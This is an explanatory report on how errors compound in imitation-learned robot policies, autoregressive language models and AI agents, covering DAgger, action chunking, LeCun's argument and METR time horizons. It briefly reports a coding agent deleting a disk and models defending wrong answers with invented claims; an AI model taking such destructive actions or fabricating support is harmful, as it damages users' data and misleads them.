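In Super Mario Bros. the expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. It always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy had no examples of standing against one. When the policy ended up there, it often stayed until time ran out. More demonstrations didn't help, because the planner never got stuck. DAgger's policies also got stuck in the early rounds, but the planner labeled those situations and the policies learned to get free.

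The final policy was still mediocre, covering an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,200 to 4,300 units long that an average human player would find fairly easy. The average rose slightly, to 3,030, when the planner made half the decisions in the second round, a quarter in the third, and so on. Without the planner's help, the data had filled with thousands of copies of the same obstacle, while a little help moved Mario on to places where labels were more useful.

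On-policy training made much less difference in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words one letter at a time. A program that read each letter separately got 82% of them right. One that also used the previous letter, and was always given the correct one in training, got 83.6%. DAgger, which trained on the program's own guesses of the previous letter, reached 85.5%. Unlike in the two-symbol sequence from 2006, the program sees a new image at each step, so a wrong guess can have only a small effect on the next one.

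### Committing to several actions at once

Most current robots use a different technique, *action chunking*. The policy predicts a series of actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before the policy uses another observation. The robot may act on one observation for half a second to a second. Two robot-learning systems from 2023, ACT and Diffusion Policy, popularized the technique, and nearly every large robot policy since has used it.

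Chunking usually raises success rates, but researchers disagree about why. It would seem likely to make errors worse, because the system checks its surroundings less often. A driver who looked at the road only every half second would be slow to correct mistakes, since a car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 14 metres in that time.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Thomas Zhang and colleagues offer a theory based on stability. They consider systems that settle down if left alone. In their definition, a displacement is at most C × ρ^t times its original size after t steps, where C is at least 1 and ρ is below 1. If C is 5 and ρ is 0.9, a displacement can be up to about 1.7 times its original size after 10 steps, but at most about 0.6 times after 20 and less than a tenth after 40.

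Simchowitz and colleagues showed that a policy reacting at every step can feed its own errors back into the system faster than the system damps them. During a chunk, the policy does not react to the results of its last few actions, so the system has time to settle. The chunk has to be long enough for the displacement to shrink. With the numbers above, a policy that took a new observation after 10 steps might react to a larger displacement than the one it started with.

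Zhang and colleagues prove that chunking avoids exponential growth under these conditions, even if the expert uses no memory and the learner sees everything the expert sees. Many robot arms meet the condition that the system be stable. They receive commands of the form "move the gripper to this position", and a fast conventional controller carries them out, so the policy is controlling a stable system made up of the arm and its controller. By contrast, a broom balanced on a hand is unstable, and acting for half a second without new observations could let it fall.

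If stability is lacking, Zhang and colleagues recommend noisy demonstrations, in which a computer slightly disturbs some of the expert's commands but records the action the expert intended. Their analysis implies that developers need not consult the expert again after training begins. In a simulation of a running two-legged animal, noisy demonstrations did about as well as more elaborate iterative methods. In a simulated humanoid, DAgger sometimes did worse because its poor early policies collected poor data.

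### Is compounding the main reason that chunks help?

Two studies from August 2026 cast doubt on whether chunking works mainly by limiting compounding. Both start from the fact that human demonstrators remember what they have just done, while most robot policies receive only the last image or two.

In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Filippo Lazzati and colleagues give the example of opening a drawer. The demonstrators moved the gripper to the handle, paused for several steps, and then pulled. The image hardly changes during the pause, so a policy without memory can't distinguish the first step of waiting from the tenth, and can only learn to pull with some probability at each step. If the demonstrators always waited ten steps, a policy that matched how often they pulled would have a 1 in 11 chance of pulling at each step, and in about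 one of every 17 attempts it would still be waiting after 30 steps. A chunk of actions that begins before the pause can contain the whole pause and the pull that follows.

To separate the possible causes, they built *delayed policies*, which make a new decision at every step but base it on an observation from several steps earlier. A delayed policy makes as many decisions as an ordinary one, so if chunking helped only by reducing the number of decisions, a delay would not help.

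The table gives success rates from their simulations. Libero-90 is a set of 90 household tasks with 50 human demonstrations each, and Libero-10 is a smaller set from the same collection. The last three rows are single tasks from the Robomimic collection, with 200 demonstrations each. In the "random delay" column, the policy used one of the last ten observations, chosen at random at every step. The last column shows results for a combination of five separately trained networks that act in chunks.

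| Task | One action at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay | Five networks, chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% | 94.1% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% | 90.6% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% | 88.3% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% | 41.5% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% | 87.6% |

On the Libero tasks, a fixed delay did about as well as chunks or better, so making fewer decisions can't be the main benefit there. On Tool Hang, where the robot assembles a small frame and hangs a tool on it, the fixed delay made up only half the difference.

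Lazzati and colleagues credit three causes. Chunks and delays both reproduce habits such as pausing. Both also reduce compounding, because the robot had strayed less at the time of an older observation. And a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several different past observations, so it behaves somewhat like a committee of policies whose mistakes partly cancel. The last column supports the third cause, since an actual committee did better still. The researchers also tested a real robot arm on three tasks, such as moving a carrot into a bowl, with 50 demonstrations per task and 50 runs per method. The fixed delay beat single actions but generally did worse than chunks, while random delays did as well as chunks or better.

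Their theory gives the same worst-case bound for chunks and delays. In smooth systems where an ordinary policy's error can grow as 2^T over T steps, a chunk or delay of k steps limits the growth to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For a task of 100 steps, that reduces the factor from about 10^30 to 26 billion if k is 10, and to about 2,600 if k is 50. These bounds show that longer chunks or delays can limit error growth, but they are still too large to show that a system is safe. They also assume that the policy can still predict the expert's actions well k steps ahead.

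Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, changed the demonstrators instead. In one simulated task, a robot picks up a table leg and screws it into a table top. The researchers wrote a program that demonstrated the task using only what the learner could see. A second version had hidden plans, pauses and repeated alignment movements, whose timing depended on what had happened earlier. A human operator provided a third set of demonstrations. All the learners saw two images at a time and predicted 15 actions, and the researchers varied how many of these the robot carried out before looking again.

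When the robot learned from the human or from the program with memory, it succeeded most often if it carried out an intermediate number of actions before looking again. When it learned from the memoryless program, it succeeded most often if it looked again after every action. Three other simulated tasks showed the same difference between human and memoryless demonstrators. So long chunks of actions mostly harmed a learner that could see what its teacher was acting on, because they delayed corrections.

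They then gave the policies more past images. With 1,000 demonstrations from the program with memory, policies that saw 12 to 20 images and carried out fewer than four actions at a time reached 93.2%. The best policy with two images carried out six actions at a time and reached 90.6%. They also tested real robots on two delicate jobs, tipping exactly one pill out of a bottle and sliding a paper slip into a tight plastic bag. Each figure in the table comes from 20 trials.

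| Images seen | Actions before looking again | One pill | Paper slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50% | 60% |
| 2 | 8 | 75% | 80% |
| 8 | 2 | 90% | 85% |
| 8 | 8 | 60% | 55% |

The advantage of longer context over chunking in the real tests is uncertain because there were only 20 trials. For the pills, the 95% intervals for the success rate run from 53% to 89% with two images and long chunks, and from 70% to 97% with eight images and short chunks. For the paper slip, the intervals overlap almost completely. Performance was also worse with 12 images than with eight, probably because learning from more input takes more data. Even with eight images, the robot got the number of pills wrong one time in ten, which is far too often for high-stakes use.

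The two studies disagree about how much compounding contributes. Across 90 tasks, Lazzati and colleagues found little relation between how much the demonstrators relied on memory and how much chunking helped. They take this as a sign that compounding matters as well. Zeng and colleagues conclude that memory matters much more than compounding.

The amount of data may explain part of the difference. With only 100 demonstrations, even the learner that copied the memoryless program did best with chunks of four, but with 200 or more it no longer did. In Lazzati and colleagues' Libero simulations, the advantage of chunks over single actions shrank from 39 percentage points with 10 demonstrations per task to 20 points with 50. Both patterns are consistent with compounding mattering most when data are scarce, but they don't prove it, because more data could also help a learner in other ways.

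Another result from Lazzati and colleagues suggests that single actions do worse partly because of the training data. They tested π0.5, a large robot policy from the company Physical Intelligence that had trained on many kinds of data before learning the Libero tasks. On three sets of tasks, it succeeded in 91% to 97% of runs with single actions, compared with 97% to 99% with chunks of ten. They suspect it did so well with single actions because the pauses had been removed from its training data.

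### What corrections fix

Zeng and colleagues also tested a later variant of DAgger in which a person decides when the learner needs help. In the original version of this variant, human-gated DAgger, the person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. This is more natural than DAgger itself, in which a human driver would have to turn a steering wheel that doesn't control the car.

Their version worked on the simulated table leg. In each round, they ran the policy until it had failed 50 times, and a person marked when each failed run began to go wrong. They then reset the simulation to that moment, had the scripted expert finish the job, and added 40 of these corrections to the training data before the next round. With three rounds for each combination of two kinds of expert and five chunk lengths, one person marked 1,500 failures in total.

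The corrections mainly fixed ordinary mistakes, such as missing the hole or failing to screw the leg in. Policies that had learned from the expert with memory still hovered over the leg, aligning it again and again without ever picking it up. The training data cover this situation well, and the expert did make each of these movements there, but the robot cannot tell that it has already made the same movement five times. The corrections may even have reinforced the problem, because they came from an expert with the same hidden habits.

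The theory of error compounding describes a learner that strays into unfamiliar situations, and DAgger is a good remedy for that. A robot that gets stuck repeating a familiar movement also fails more often on long tasks, but it needs memory or a different teacher. A developer who sees only that success falls as tasks get longer could easily spend a lot of effort on the wrong remedy.

Corrections also had little effect on the best chunk length, which did not change noticeably for the expert with memory and became slightly shorter for the one without. Zeng and colleagues take this as further evidence that compounding is the smaller factor. However, they tested this on only one task, and three rounds of 40 corrections may not have removed all the compounding.

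### Who can show the recovery, and where

DAgger and its descendants need an expert who knows what to do in the situations the learner gets into, which is harder than doing the task well. A driver who has never skidded on ice can demonstrate normal driving perfectly but give useless labels for a skid. The Mario planner could label any situation because it could simulate what would follow. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, the scripted expert sometimes failed to recover from the learner's mistakes, and the researchers discarded a case after ten failed attempts. The training data therefore left out the situations from which this expert could not recover. These situations also have the largest u, and if nobody can correct a mistake, no expert can demonstrate how to recover from it.

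Learning to recover from mistakes also requires letting them happen. In the games, a fall wasted only a few seconds, and the simulated table leg could be reset to the moment before it slipped. *Physical AI* notes that real attempts use time, equipment and energy, and often need people to supervise the robot and reset the scene. A failure may also damage an object or leave the robot unable to continue with its plan. Noisy demonstrations reduce the danger because the expert stays in charge and the untrained policy never controls the machine. But the disturbances still have to be large enough to teach the policy something and small enough for the expert to correct every time, which is easier to arrange for a robot arm in a laboratory than for a car on a motorway.

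A simulator lets a robot make mistakes without serious consequences, but it introduces a new distribution shift if it differs from the real world. Zeng and colleagues used two simulators for the same task of pushing a T-shaped block across a table, because one modelled contact in more detail and the other ran faster. They warn that the choice of simulator can materially affect how the block moves. A surgical robot could make its early mistakes in simulation or on artificial tissue. How well it could then correct its mistakes on a patient would depend on how closely the substitute cuts, tears and bleeds like real tissue.

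## Do language models drift further from the truth as they write?

A language model writes a long answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. It picks each token based on the question and everything it has written so far. A model that uses its own output as input in this way is called *autoregressive*. A wrong token remains in the input for the rest of the answer, which is the same problem the drifting car had. Yann LeCun, for years Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that this makes long answers unreliable and that training can't fix it.

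### LeCun's argument

LeCun set the argument out in a social media thread in 2023, which a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive language models always go wrong"), reproduces. All possible answers form a tree, in which each branch is a choice of next token, and some branches lead to correct answers. If e is the probability that any one token leaves the correct part of the tree, then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

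(1 − e)^n

This is the long-task formula from the start of the report, with e in place of ε and n in place of T. LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would need models that are just as fluent without being autoregressive. He used the formula again in a keynote at MIT that July, according to *Objective-Driven AI*, one listener's notes on the talk. In slides for a Harvard lecture in March 2024, he called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

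LeCun appears to have last used the formula at a New York University seminar in September 2025. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes the slide, which has the same conclusion but includes the words "assuming independence of errors". He had already called independence "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview, excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*.

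By June 2026 he was giving other reasons. The Taiwanese financial news site 鉅亨網, in *圖靈獎得主楊立昆給出AI模型的下一步！重砲批判LLM*, reported him as saying that language models cannot become reliable and safe. He argued that nothing built into them checks their output against the facts, and that nobody can guarantee what an agent based on one will do. These objections don't depend on the formula, so they could be right even if the formula is wrong.

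### What counts as an error?

Miranda lists three assumptions the formula needs: the error rate is the same at every position, errors are independent, and the model never recovers from one. The formula also needs a value for e. An answer of 700 tokens, about a page of text, would be right less than 0.1% of the time if e were 1%, but 90% of the time if e were 1 in 6,600. LeCun's slides give no measured value, so the formula alone doesn't show at what length answers become unreliable.

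Measuring e requires deciding what counts as leaving the correct part of the tree. Suppose a model writes "17 × 6 = 112. No, that should be 102" and goes on to the right result. If correct answers may contain corrected mistakes, the model never left the correct part of the tree. In that case e is the chance of writing a token after which no correct answer can follow, and this may be close to zero for as long as the model can keep writing. If correct answers may not contain mistakes, e is the chance of making any mistake at a given token, and (1 − e)^n is the chance of a flawless text. Few users need flawless text, at least in the working that comes before an answer. The argument looks strongest when a reader combines the error rate from the second definition with the first definition's condition that no correct answer can follow.

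In a related argument, *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) points out that small gaps between a model's log-probabilities and the true ones add up along a text, so the probability of the whole text is off by a factor that grows exponentially with its length. For example, a model that gives each token of a human text 99% of its true probability gives a 1,000-token text only 0.004% of its true probability. This gap has little to do with mistakes, because users want a correct answer and many different texts can provide one. Two good writers would also differ exponentially in how likely they are to produce any particular book if one chose "but" over "however" slightly more often than the other.

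### Are all tokens equally risky?

Most tokens in ordinary prose are hardly decisions at all. After "the United States of", a competent model is very unlikely to go wrong. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, therefore divide tokens into two groups. In an answer of n tokens, k are *key tokens*, such as factual claims, logical operators, and references to something much earlier in the text. Key tokens have an error rate e_key, the rest have a much lower rate e_non, and the chance that the whole answer is right is roughly

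(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

They expect e_non to approach zero as the text supplies more context. Length would then affect accuracy only by adding key tokens, so its effect would depend on how fast their number, k, grows. The table shows the chance of a correct answer if key tokens have an error rate of 1%, other tokens are always correct, and the first 1,000 tokens include 90 key ones.

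| How the number of key tokens grows | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every token is a key token (LeCun's formula) | 0.004% | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| Always 9% of the text | 40% | 0.01% | Practically 0 |
| With the square root of the length | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of the length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Stops at 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The figure of 9% comes from an earlier study by Fang and colleagues, who looked for tokens in natural text that a model predicts much better when it can see distant context. Their measurement supports the claim that few tokens depend on distant text, but it doesn't show which tokens are likely to be wrong or which errors would ruin an answer. And if key tokens always make up 9% of a text, reliability still falls exponentially as the text gets longer, though about eleven times more slowly than if every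 token were key.

Reliability avoids exponential decay only if k, the number of critical choices, grows more slowly than the text. Arbuzov and colleagues hypothesize that it does, because even a book-length argument may rest on a limited number of such choices. They also cite a system that discarded 99% of the stored context and lost less than 1.5% of its accuracy, but that result concerns how much of a text a model needs to keep available, not how many things it must get right as it writes. They acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark, and that they argued for their decay curves from supporting evidence rather than fitting them to data. Their paper gives good reasons to doubt that the error rate is constant, but it doesn't establish what should replace that assumption.

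The error per token can also rise as sentences get longer. *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling* (2022) tested two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and found that their total error in estimating a sentence's probability grew more than proportionally with the sentence's length. The models were scoring sentences from a test set, not continuing their own text, so their earlier mistakes can't be the cause. Longer sentences tend to be rarer, and the models were worse at estimating the probability of rare sentences.

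### One error makes another likelier

Multiplication is a good way to test whether the errors in a model's answer are independent, because the last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors. For example, 347 × 286 ends in 2 because 7 × 6 is 42. A model that has written the earlier digits of the answer incorrectly should be just as able to get the last one right.

The two language models in *Language Models Do Hard Arithmetic Tasks Easily and Hardly Do Easy Arithmetic Tasks* (2024) were more accurate on the last digit, and more confident, when the digits before it were correct than when they were wrong. So their errors weren't independent, even though arithmetic gave no reason for them to be connected. The result also suggests that something inside the models differed between the two cases, even though they couldn't produce the whole correct answer on their own.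 An internal difference between correct and incorrect text is at least part of what a model needs to correct its errors.

When errors depend on one another, more runs can be flawless but the bad ones can be worse, as with the clustered errors described earlier. Arbuzov and colleagues describe how a bad run might look in prose. After a mistake on a key token, the text that follows agrees with the mistake, and the result is fluent but wrong. Showing that errors depend on one another refutes the formula, but that dependence may be a worse problem for long answers. Independence is therefore the assumption that LeCun could most easily give up.

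### What happens if the system can recover?

The third assumption matters more. Suppose that a system is either on track or off track at each step. If it is on track, it has a 1% chance of going off at the next step. If it is off track, it has a 20% chance of returning. Write p for the long-run share of time off track. Departures and returns must balance, so

0.01 × (1 − p) = 0.20 × p

which gives p = 0.01/0.21, or about 4.8%. A system that starts on track comes close to this level within about 20 steps and stays there. Over 1,000 steps it goes off track nine or ten times, for five steps on average. LeCun's formula gives it a 0.004% chance of success, which is indeed the chance that it never leaves the track. But if all that matters is where it is at the end, it succeeds about 95% of the time, whether the task has 100 steps or 100,000.

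The next table shows how likely the system is to be off track at a given step, for different chances of returning. The chance of going off track is still 1%.

| Chance of returning at each step | Off track at step 10 | At step 100 | At step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (LeCun's formula) | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 61% | 91% |
| 1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 20% | 4% | 5% | 5% |

The third row is the two-symbol sequence from 2006, in which only another slip could correct a slip. The first three rows are almost the same after ten steps, so it takes long runs to distinguish a system that rarely recovers from one that never does. Miranda proposes making this comparison by fitting both the formula and a two-state model to success rates at different lengths, but he reports no results.

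To recover from a mistake, a language model has to write a correction. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* observes that such a model has no hidden state that lasts from one token to the next, only the text so far. An early mistake can therefore harm later steps only through the text, and a written correction reaches them the same way.

*Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Liao, 2026) assumes, but does not derive, that every step blurs the difference between a correct and an incorrect line of reasoning by some fixed proportion. Under that assumption, its theorem shows that the model's "decision advantage" shrinks exponentially, which might seem to rule out recovery. This advantage is the probability that the right conclusion is true, given the model's internal state, minus the probability that it is false. With a loss of 1% per step, a perfect advantage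 of 1 falls to 0.1 after 229 steps.

The two-state system also loses information about its past. After 20 steps, it is almost impossible to tell whether it started on track or off, yet it is on track 95% of the time. The lost information does no harm because something pulls the system back towards the track at each step. Liao's theorem excludes any such pull by assuming that there are no resets, no backtracking, and no outside structure to remove the accumulated uncertainty. A model that can reread the question at every step may not meet these conditions. Even if it does, autoregressive models can use Liao's remedy, which is to break the reasoning into short segments with a fresh consolidation between them.

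The question for a real language model is then how often it returns, and the evidence has changed a good deal since 2022.

### Learning from human text, then continuing its own

A language model's first and longest phase of training is a form of behaviour cloning. The model learns to predict each next token of human text, always with the human's actual words before it. In use, it has to continue its own words. Researchers call this mismatch *exposure bias*, and it also caused problems for Pomerleau's van. Writers also tend to delete their mistakes before publishing, so the training text contains few examples of somebody noticing a mistake and correcting it.

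In *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022), Arora and colleagues used the theory of imitation learning to measure the effect. They estimated how much a model's total error exceeded what its average error per step would account for, and found that the excess grew with the length of the text. *Perplexity*, the usual test of a language model, does not capture this growth because it measures how well the model predicts the next token of human text. The correlation between the accumulated error per token and the entropy rate, from which perplexity is calculated, was only 0.40. A developer who chose models by perplexity could have picked one that wrote long texts badly.

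Arora and colleagues also discuss GPT-2's well-known tendency to repeat itself when a program always chose the most likely continuation. They hypothesize that accumulated error is one cause of such repetition, and of the narrow vocabulary and lack of coherence in the text of large models. Their measure compares the model's text with the text it learned from, so a page of well-written falsehoods could score well. The study therefore shows that older models drifted away from human writing, but not whether they drifted from the truth.

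### Defending a false answer

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions that take several steps to work out but have a one-word answer, such as whether a given number is prime. The models usually answered before explaining. When the answer was wrong, the explanation tended to support it with another false claim, such as an invented factorisation of a prime number. When the researchers showed each model its false claims individually in new conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% as wrong and GPT-4 recognised 87%.

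So the models could often reject a false claim they had just made when the earlier answer was no longer in the text. While that answer remained, it made the false claim more likely. In the two-state system, the chance of returning to the truth was therefore low just after an early commitment to a wrong answer.

A good part of this happens because a model that must say "yes" or "no" in its first token has to answer before it can work through the question. In the same study, asking models to reason step by step before answering reduced the errors considerably, although some models still made mistakes in their reasoning and then built on them. Since late 2024, developers have trained *reasoning models* to write out their working before they commit to an answer, which avoids the problem of answering first that Zhang and colleagues tested. It also makes the text much longer, which should make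 the answers worse according to LeCun's formula.

### Can models repair their own mistakes?

Telling a model to check its work can make its answers less accurate. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, giving the models no hint about whether their first answers were right. On grade-school mathematics problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and to 89.0% after two. Some earlier studies reported gains, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising, which nobody can do in real use.

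If 95.5% of answers are already right, a reviewer who doubts answers at random will do far more harm than good. A review helps only if it finds mistakes more reliably than it raises false alarms, and GPT-4's reviews in 2023 did not.

In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) tested whether 14 non-reasoning models could recover from an error in the middle of an answer. He planted the same error either in the user's message or in what appeared to be the model's own output. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of errors in their own output that they could correct when the error came from the user. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced this gap by 89.3%.

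That improvement would be hard to explain if the models lacked the ability to find the error, since one word can't teach arithmetic. The word does make a correction a more natural continuation, whereas in finished human text a plain statement is usually followed by another that agrees with it. Tsui suggests training data is the reason, since demonstrations written by people seldom include a mistake and its correction.

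Reasoning models write words like "wait" without being prompted to. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning on the correctness of its final answers, without first giving it worked examples to study. On a mathematics competition for American school students, its accuracy on a first attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its answers grew longer, and it began to go back over earlier steps. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that every extra token makes success less likely. However, they don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting mistakes, because the model may also have made fewer to begin with.

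In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested recovery more directly by inserting irrelevant or misleading passages into models' reasoning. The models were good at recognising such passages when asked to judge them, but often failed to recover when the same passages appeared in their own reasoning. The gap that Zhang and colleagues found in 2023 had therefore not disappeared. However, the inserted passages may be unlike the mistakes a model makes by itself, and the model may have had no practice in recovering from them.

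### Why practice on its own output can teach recovery

In one common form of reinforcement learning, a model writes many attempts at the same problem and a program scores the final answers. Training then raises the probability of every token in the attempts that scored above average and lowers it in the others. This is on-policy training because the model learns from its own attempts.

Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, each scored 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it isn't. In 60 of them it makes no mistakes and gets the answer right. In the other 40 it makes a mistake, and in 10 of those it notices the mistake, corrects it and gets the answer right. The average score is 0.7. The 10 corrected attempts score 0.3 above the average, so training makes the tokens that corrected the mistakes more likely. The 30 uncorrected attempts score 0.7 below the average, so training makes what the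 model wrote instead of a correction less likely. The model is then more likely to correct similar mistakes.

The same calculation shows that this training puts little pressure on a model to stop slipping if the model learns to repair nearly all its slips. At first, the 40 attempts with a slip average 0.25, well below 0.7, so training also discourages the slips. If the model later repairs nearly all of them, attempts with and without slips score about the same. Such a model may keep a fairly high error rate per step and still produce reliable answers. Anyone who put that rate into LeCun's formula would badly underestimate the model's reliability.

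Unlike DAgger, this training doesn't need an expert to show the model how to correct a mistake. The model has to find a correction by chance, and training then reinforces the attempts that score well. If the model never recovers from some kind of mistake, training has no recovery to reinforce. An attempt that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning gets the same score as one with good reasoning, so training can reinforce the bad reasoning too. Training also needs problems whose answers a program or a person can judge, which are easier to find for algebra than for legal advice.

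Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) compared the two kinds of training in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*. Teaching a model to imitate recorded corrections worked poorly, partly because the recorded mistakes differed from the ones the model later made. Reinforcement learning on the model's own first and second attempts improved self-correction by 15.6 percentage points on a set of mathematics problems and 9.1 on a set of programming tasks. As with the racing kart, training worked better when it used the system's own attempts.

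In the 2024 interview, LeCun accepted that developers can correct for errors by training a model on its answers to many questions, and guessed that they could cover perhaps 80% of what people ask. But there are vastly more possible prompts than developers can cover, and he expects a model to fail on those unlike anything in its training. A model's skill at recovering from errors may carry over to new questions better than memorised answers do, but it isn't guaranteed to carry over to all of them.

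### Would a different design avoid the problem?

LeCun's alternatives include *energy-based models*, which give each complete answer a single score, with lower scores for better answers. In principle, such a model can revise an early word to fit a later one. But *Why Energy-Based Models?* (2026) explains that turning the scores into probabilities requires adding up a term for every possible answer. With 50,000 tokens to choose from, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. An autoregressive model avoids this sum by considering one token at a time, which LeCun blames for the compounding of errors.

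LeCun also wants systems to plan with a *world model*, a learned model that predicts the results of the system's actions. A personal blog post, *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, objects that these predictions also have errors, which would accumulate over a long plan. In the June 2026 interview, LeCun accepted that a world model's predictions may be inaccurate and that its designers may give it the wrong objective, but he thinks people could find and fix such failures more easily than those of a language model.

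In LeCun's favourite example, a traveller going from New York to Paris replans along the way instead of planning every movement in advance. New observations would keep a world model's errors from piling up, but developers can give a language model new observations too, as they do when an agent runs its code and reads the result. *Summary of Yann LeCun's talk at Northeastern* (2023) records a similar concession from early in the debate, that a planner on top of a language model, or a chain of written reasoning, could solve the problem. If so, the "major redesign" need not replace the autoregressive model.

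### Errors that no later text can repair

Language models do not, in general, make errors at a constant rate or independently of one another, but dropping these two assumptions can make long answers look either more or less reliable. Dropping the third assumption, that a model cannot recover from an error, weakens LeCun's argument most, because even a moderate chance of recovery stops reliability from falling with length. The formula still applies to errors that cannot be corrected.

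Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, builds this restriction into his definition. He measures *drift*, the distance between what the model has written and a reference answer, in terms of meaning. Synonyms and paraphrases add nothing. Drift begins only when the model has committed itself to a meaning from which the right answer can no longer be reached. Suppose that, as long as the answer is still acceptable, each new token has at least a probability ε of making it unacceptable. The chance of an acceptable answer of L tokens is then at most

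e^(−εL)

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If ε is 1 in 10,000, that is at most 90% for 1,000 tokens and 37% for 10,000. Smaller deviations make things worse, because each one leaves less tolerance for the next.

This is a more careful version of LeCun's argument, but it depends mainly on two premises. The first is that ε never falls to zero at any step, which is false if only a limited number of tokens can be fatal, as Arbuzov and colleagues suppose. The second is that adding more text never brings an answer closer to the reference, so nothing the model writes later can undo an earlier error. That is reasonable for a speech, where the audience has already heard the mistake, but wrong for working that a reader will ignore, where the model can fully repair an error by writing "No, that should be 102".

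Majumdar also argues that code withstands errors better than poetry, because most dependencies in code are local, whereas a poem's rhymes and tone connect distant lines. His measurements support the claim about dependencies, at least over passages of 32 tokens, but they don't show how errors spread. His bound for tasks with local dependencies still allows reliability to fall exponentially, so it doesn't establish how large code's advantage would be.

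In the two-state system, a few irreparable errors are enough to bring back exponential decay. If the chance of going off track is still 1% and the chance of returning is still 20%, but one departure in a hundred is final, the chance of a final error is about 9% over 1,000 steps, about 61% over 10,000, and nearly 100% over 100,000. The chance of avoiding a final error decays exponentially, at roughly a hundredth of the original rate. A developer who watched the system recover from its first fifty mistakes would have had no reason to expect this.

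A language model may be unable to correct an error because it has a false belief that rereading won't expose, or because it has run out of room to write. An error can also be final because somebody has already acted on the text. In the June 2026 interview, LeCun pointed out that a user can ask again after a wrong answer, while a robot often can't take back a wrong movement. He also mentioned a coding agent that had deleted a disk by mistake. The agent's command was made of tokens like any other text, but a correction in the next line would have come too late to prevent the deletion.

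High-stakes use is difficult even when a system can recover from every error. A system with a 1 in 100 chance of going off track at each step, and a 20% chance of returning at each step once it has, is off track 4.8% of the time. That is too often for a user who needs 99.9% reliability when the answer counts. To meet that target with the same chance of returning, the system would have to reduce its chance of going off track to about 1 in 5,000 per step. If it could not recover, meeting the target over 1,000 steps would require a chance of about 1 in a million per step.

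## How does an AI agent's failure rate change with the length of the task?

Researchers who test AI agents usually know how long each task takes a person and whether the agent completed it. They seldom know the agent's chance of going wrong at each step, or its chance of recovering. From the data they have, they try to estimate the agent's *hazard rate*, the chance that it fails at the next moment if it has not failed so far. The hazard rate should rise during a task if errors make later errors more likely, and stay constant if every minute of work carries the same risk. It could also fall, for instance if most failures come from misunderstanding the task at the start.

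### METR's time horizon

Most of the data come from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR proposed describing an agent by its *50% time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the agent completes with 50% success. This time horizon is measured in minutes or hours of human work, whereas the horizon T counts steps. It also doesn't measure how long the agent runs. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

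METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures an agent's time horizon. To find how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals to do most of them and averages the times of those who succeed. It uses estimates for the rest. The agent attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The 50% and 80% time horizons are the human times at which this curve crosses 50% and 80%, so they are not separate measurements.

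Nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score them. Each has to be a single piece of work. Solving a thousand one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

The 80% time horizon is much shorter than the 50% time horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. GPT-5, from August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, according to *tdko's shortform*, a forum post that relayed METR's results.

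The 50% time horizon has since risen a great deal, but the estimates have become less certain. The forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* quotes METR's first estimate for that model, which had a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

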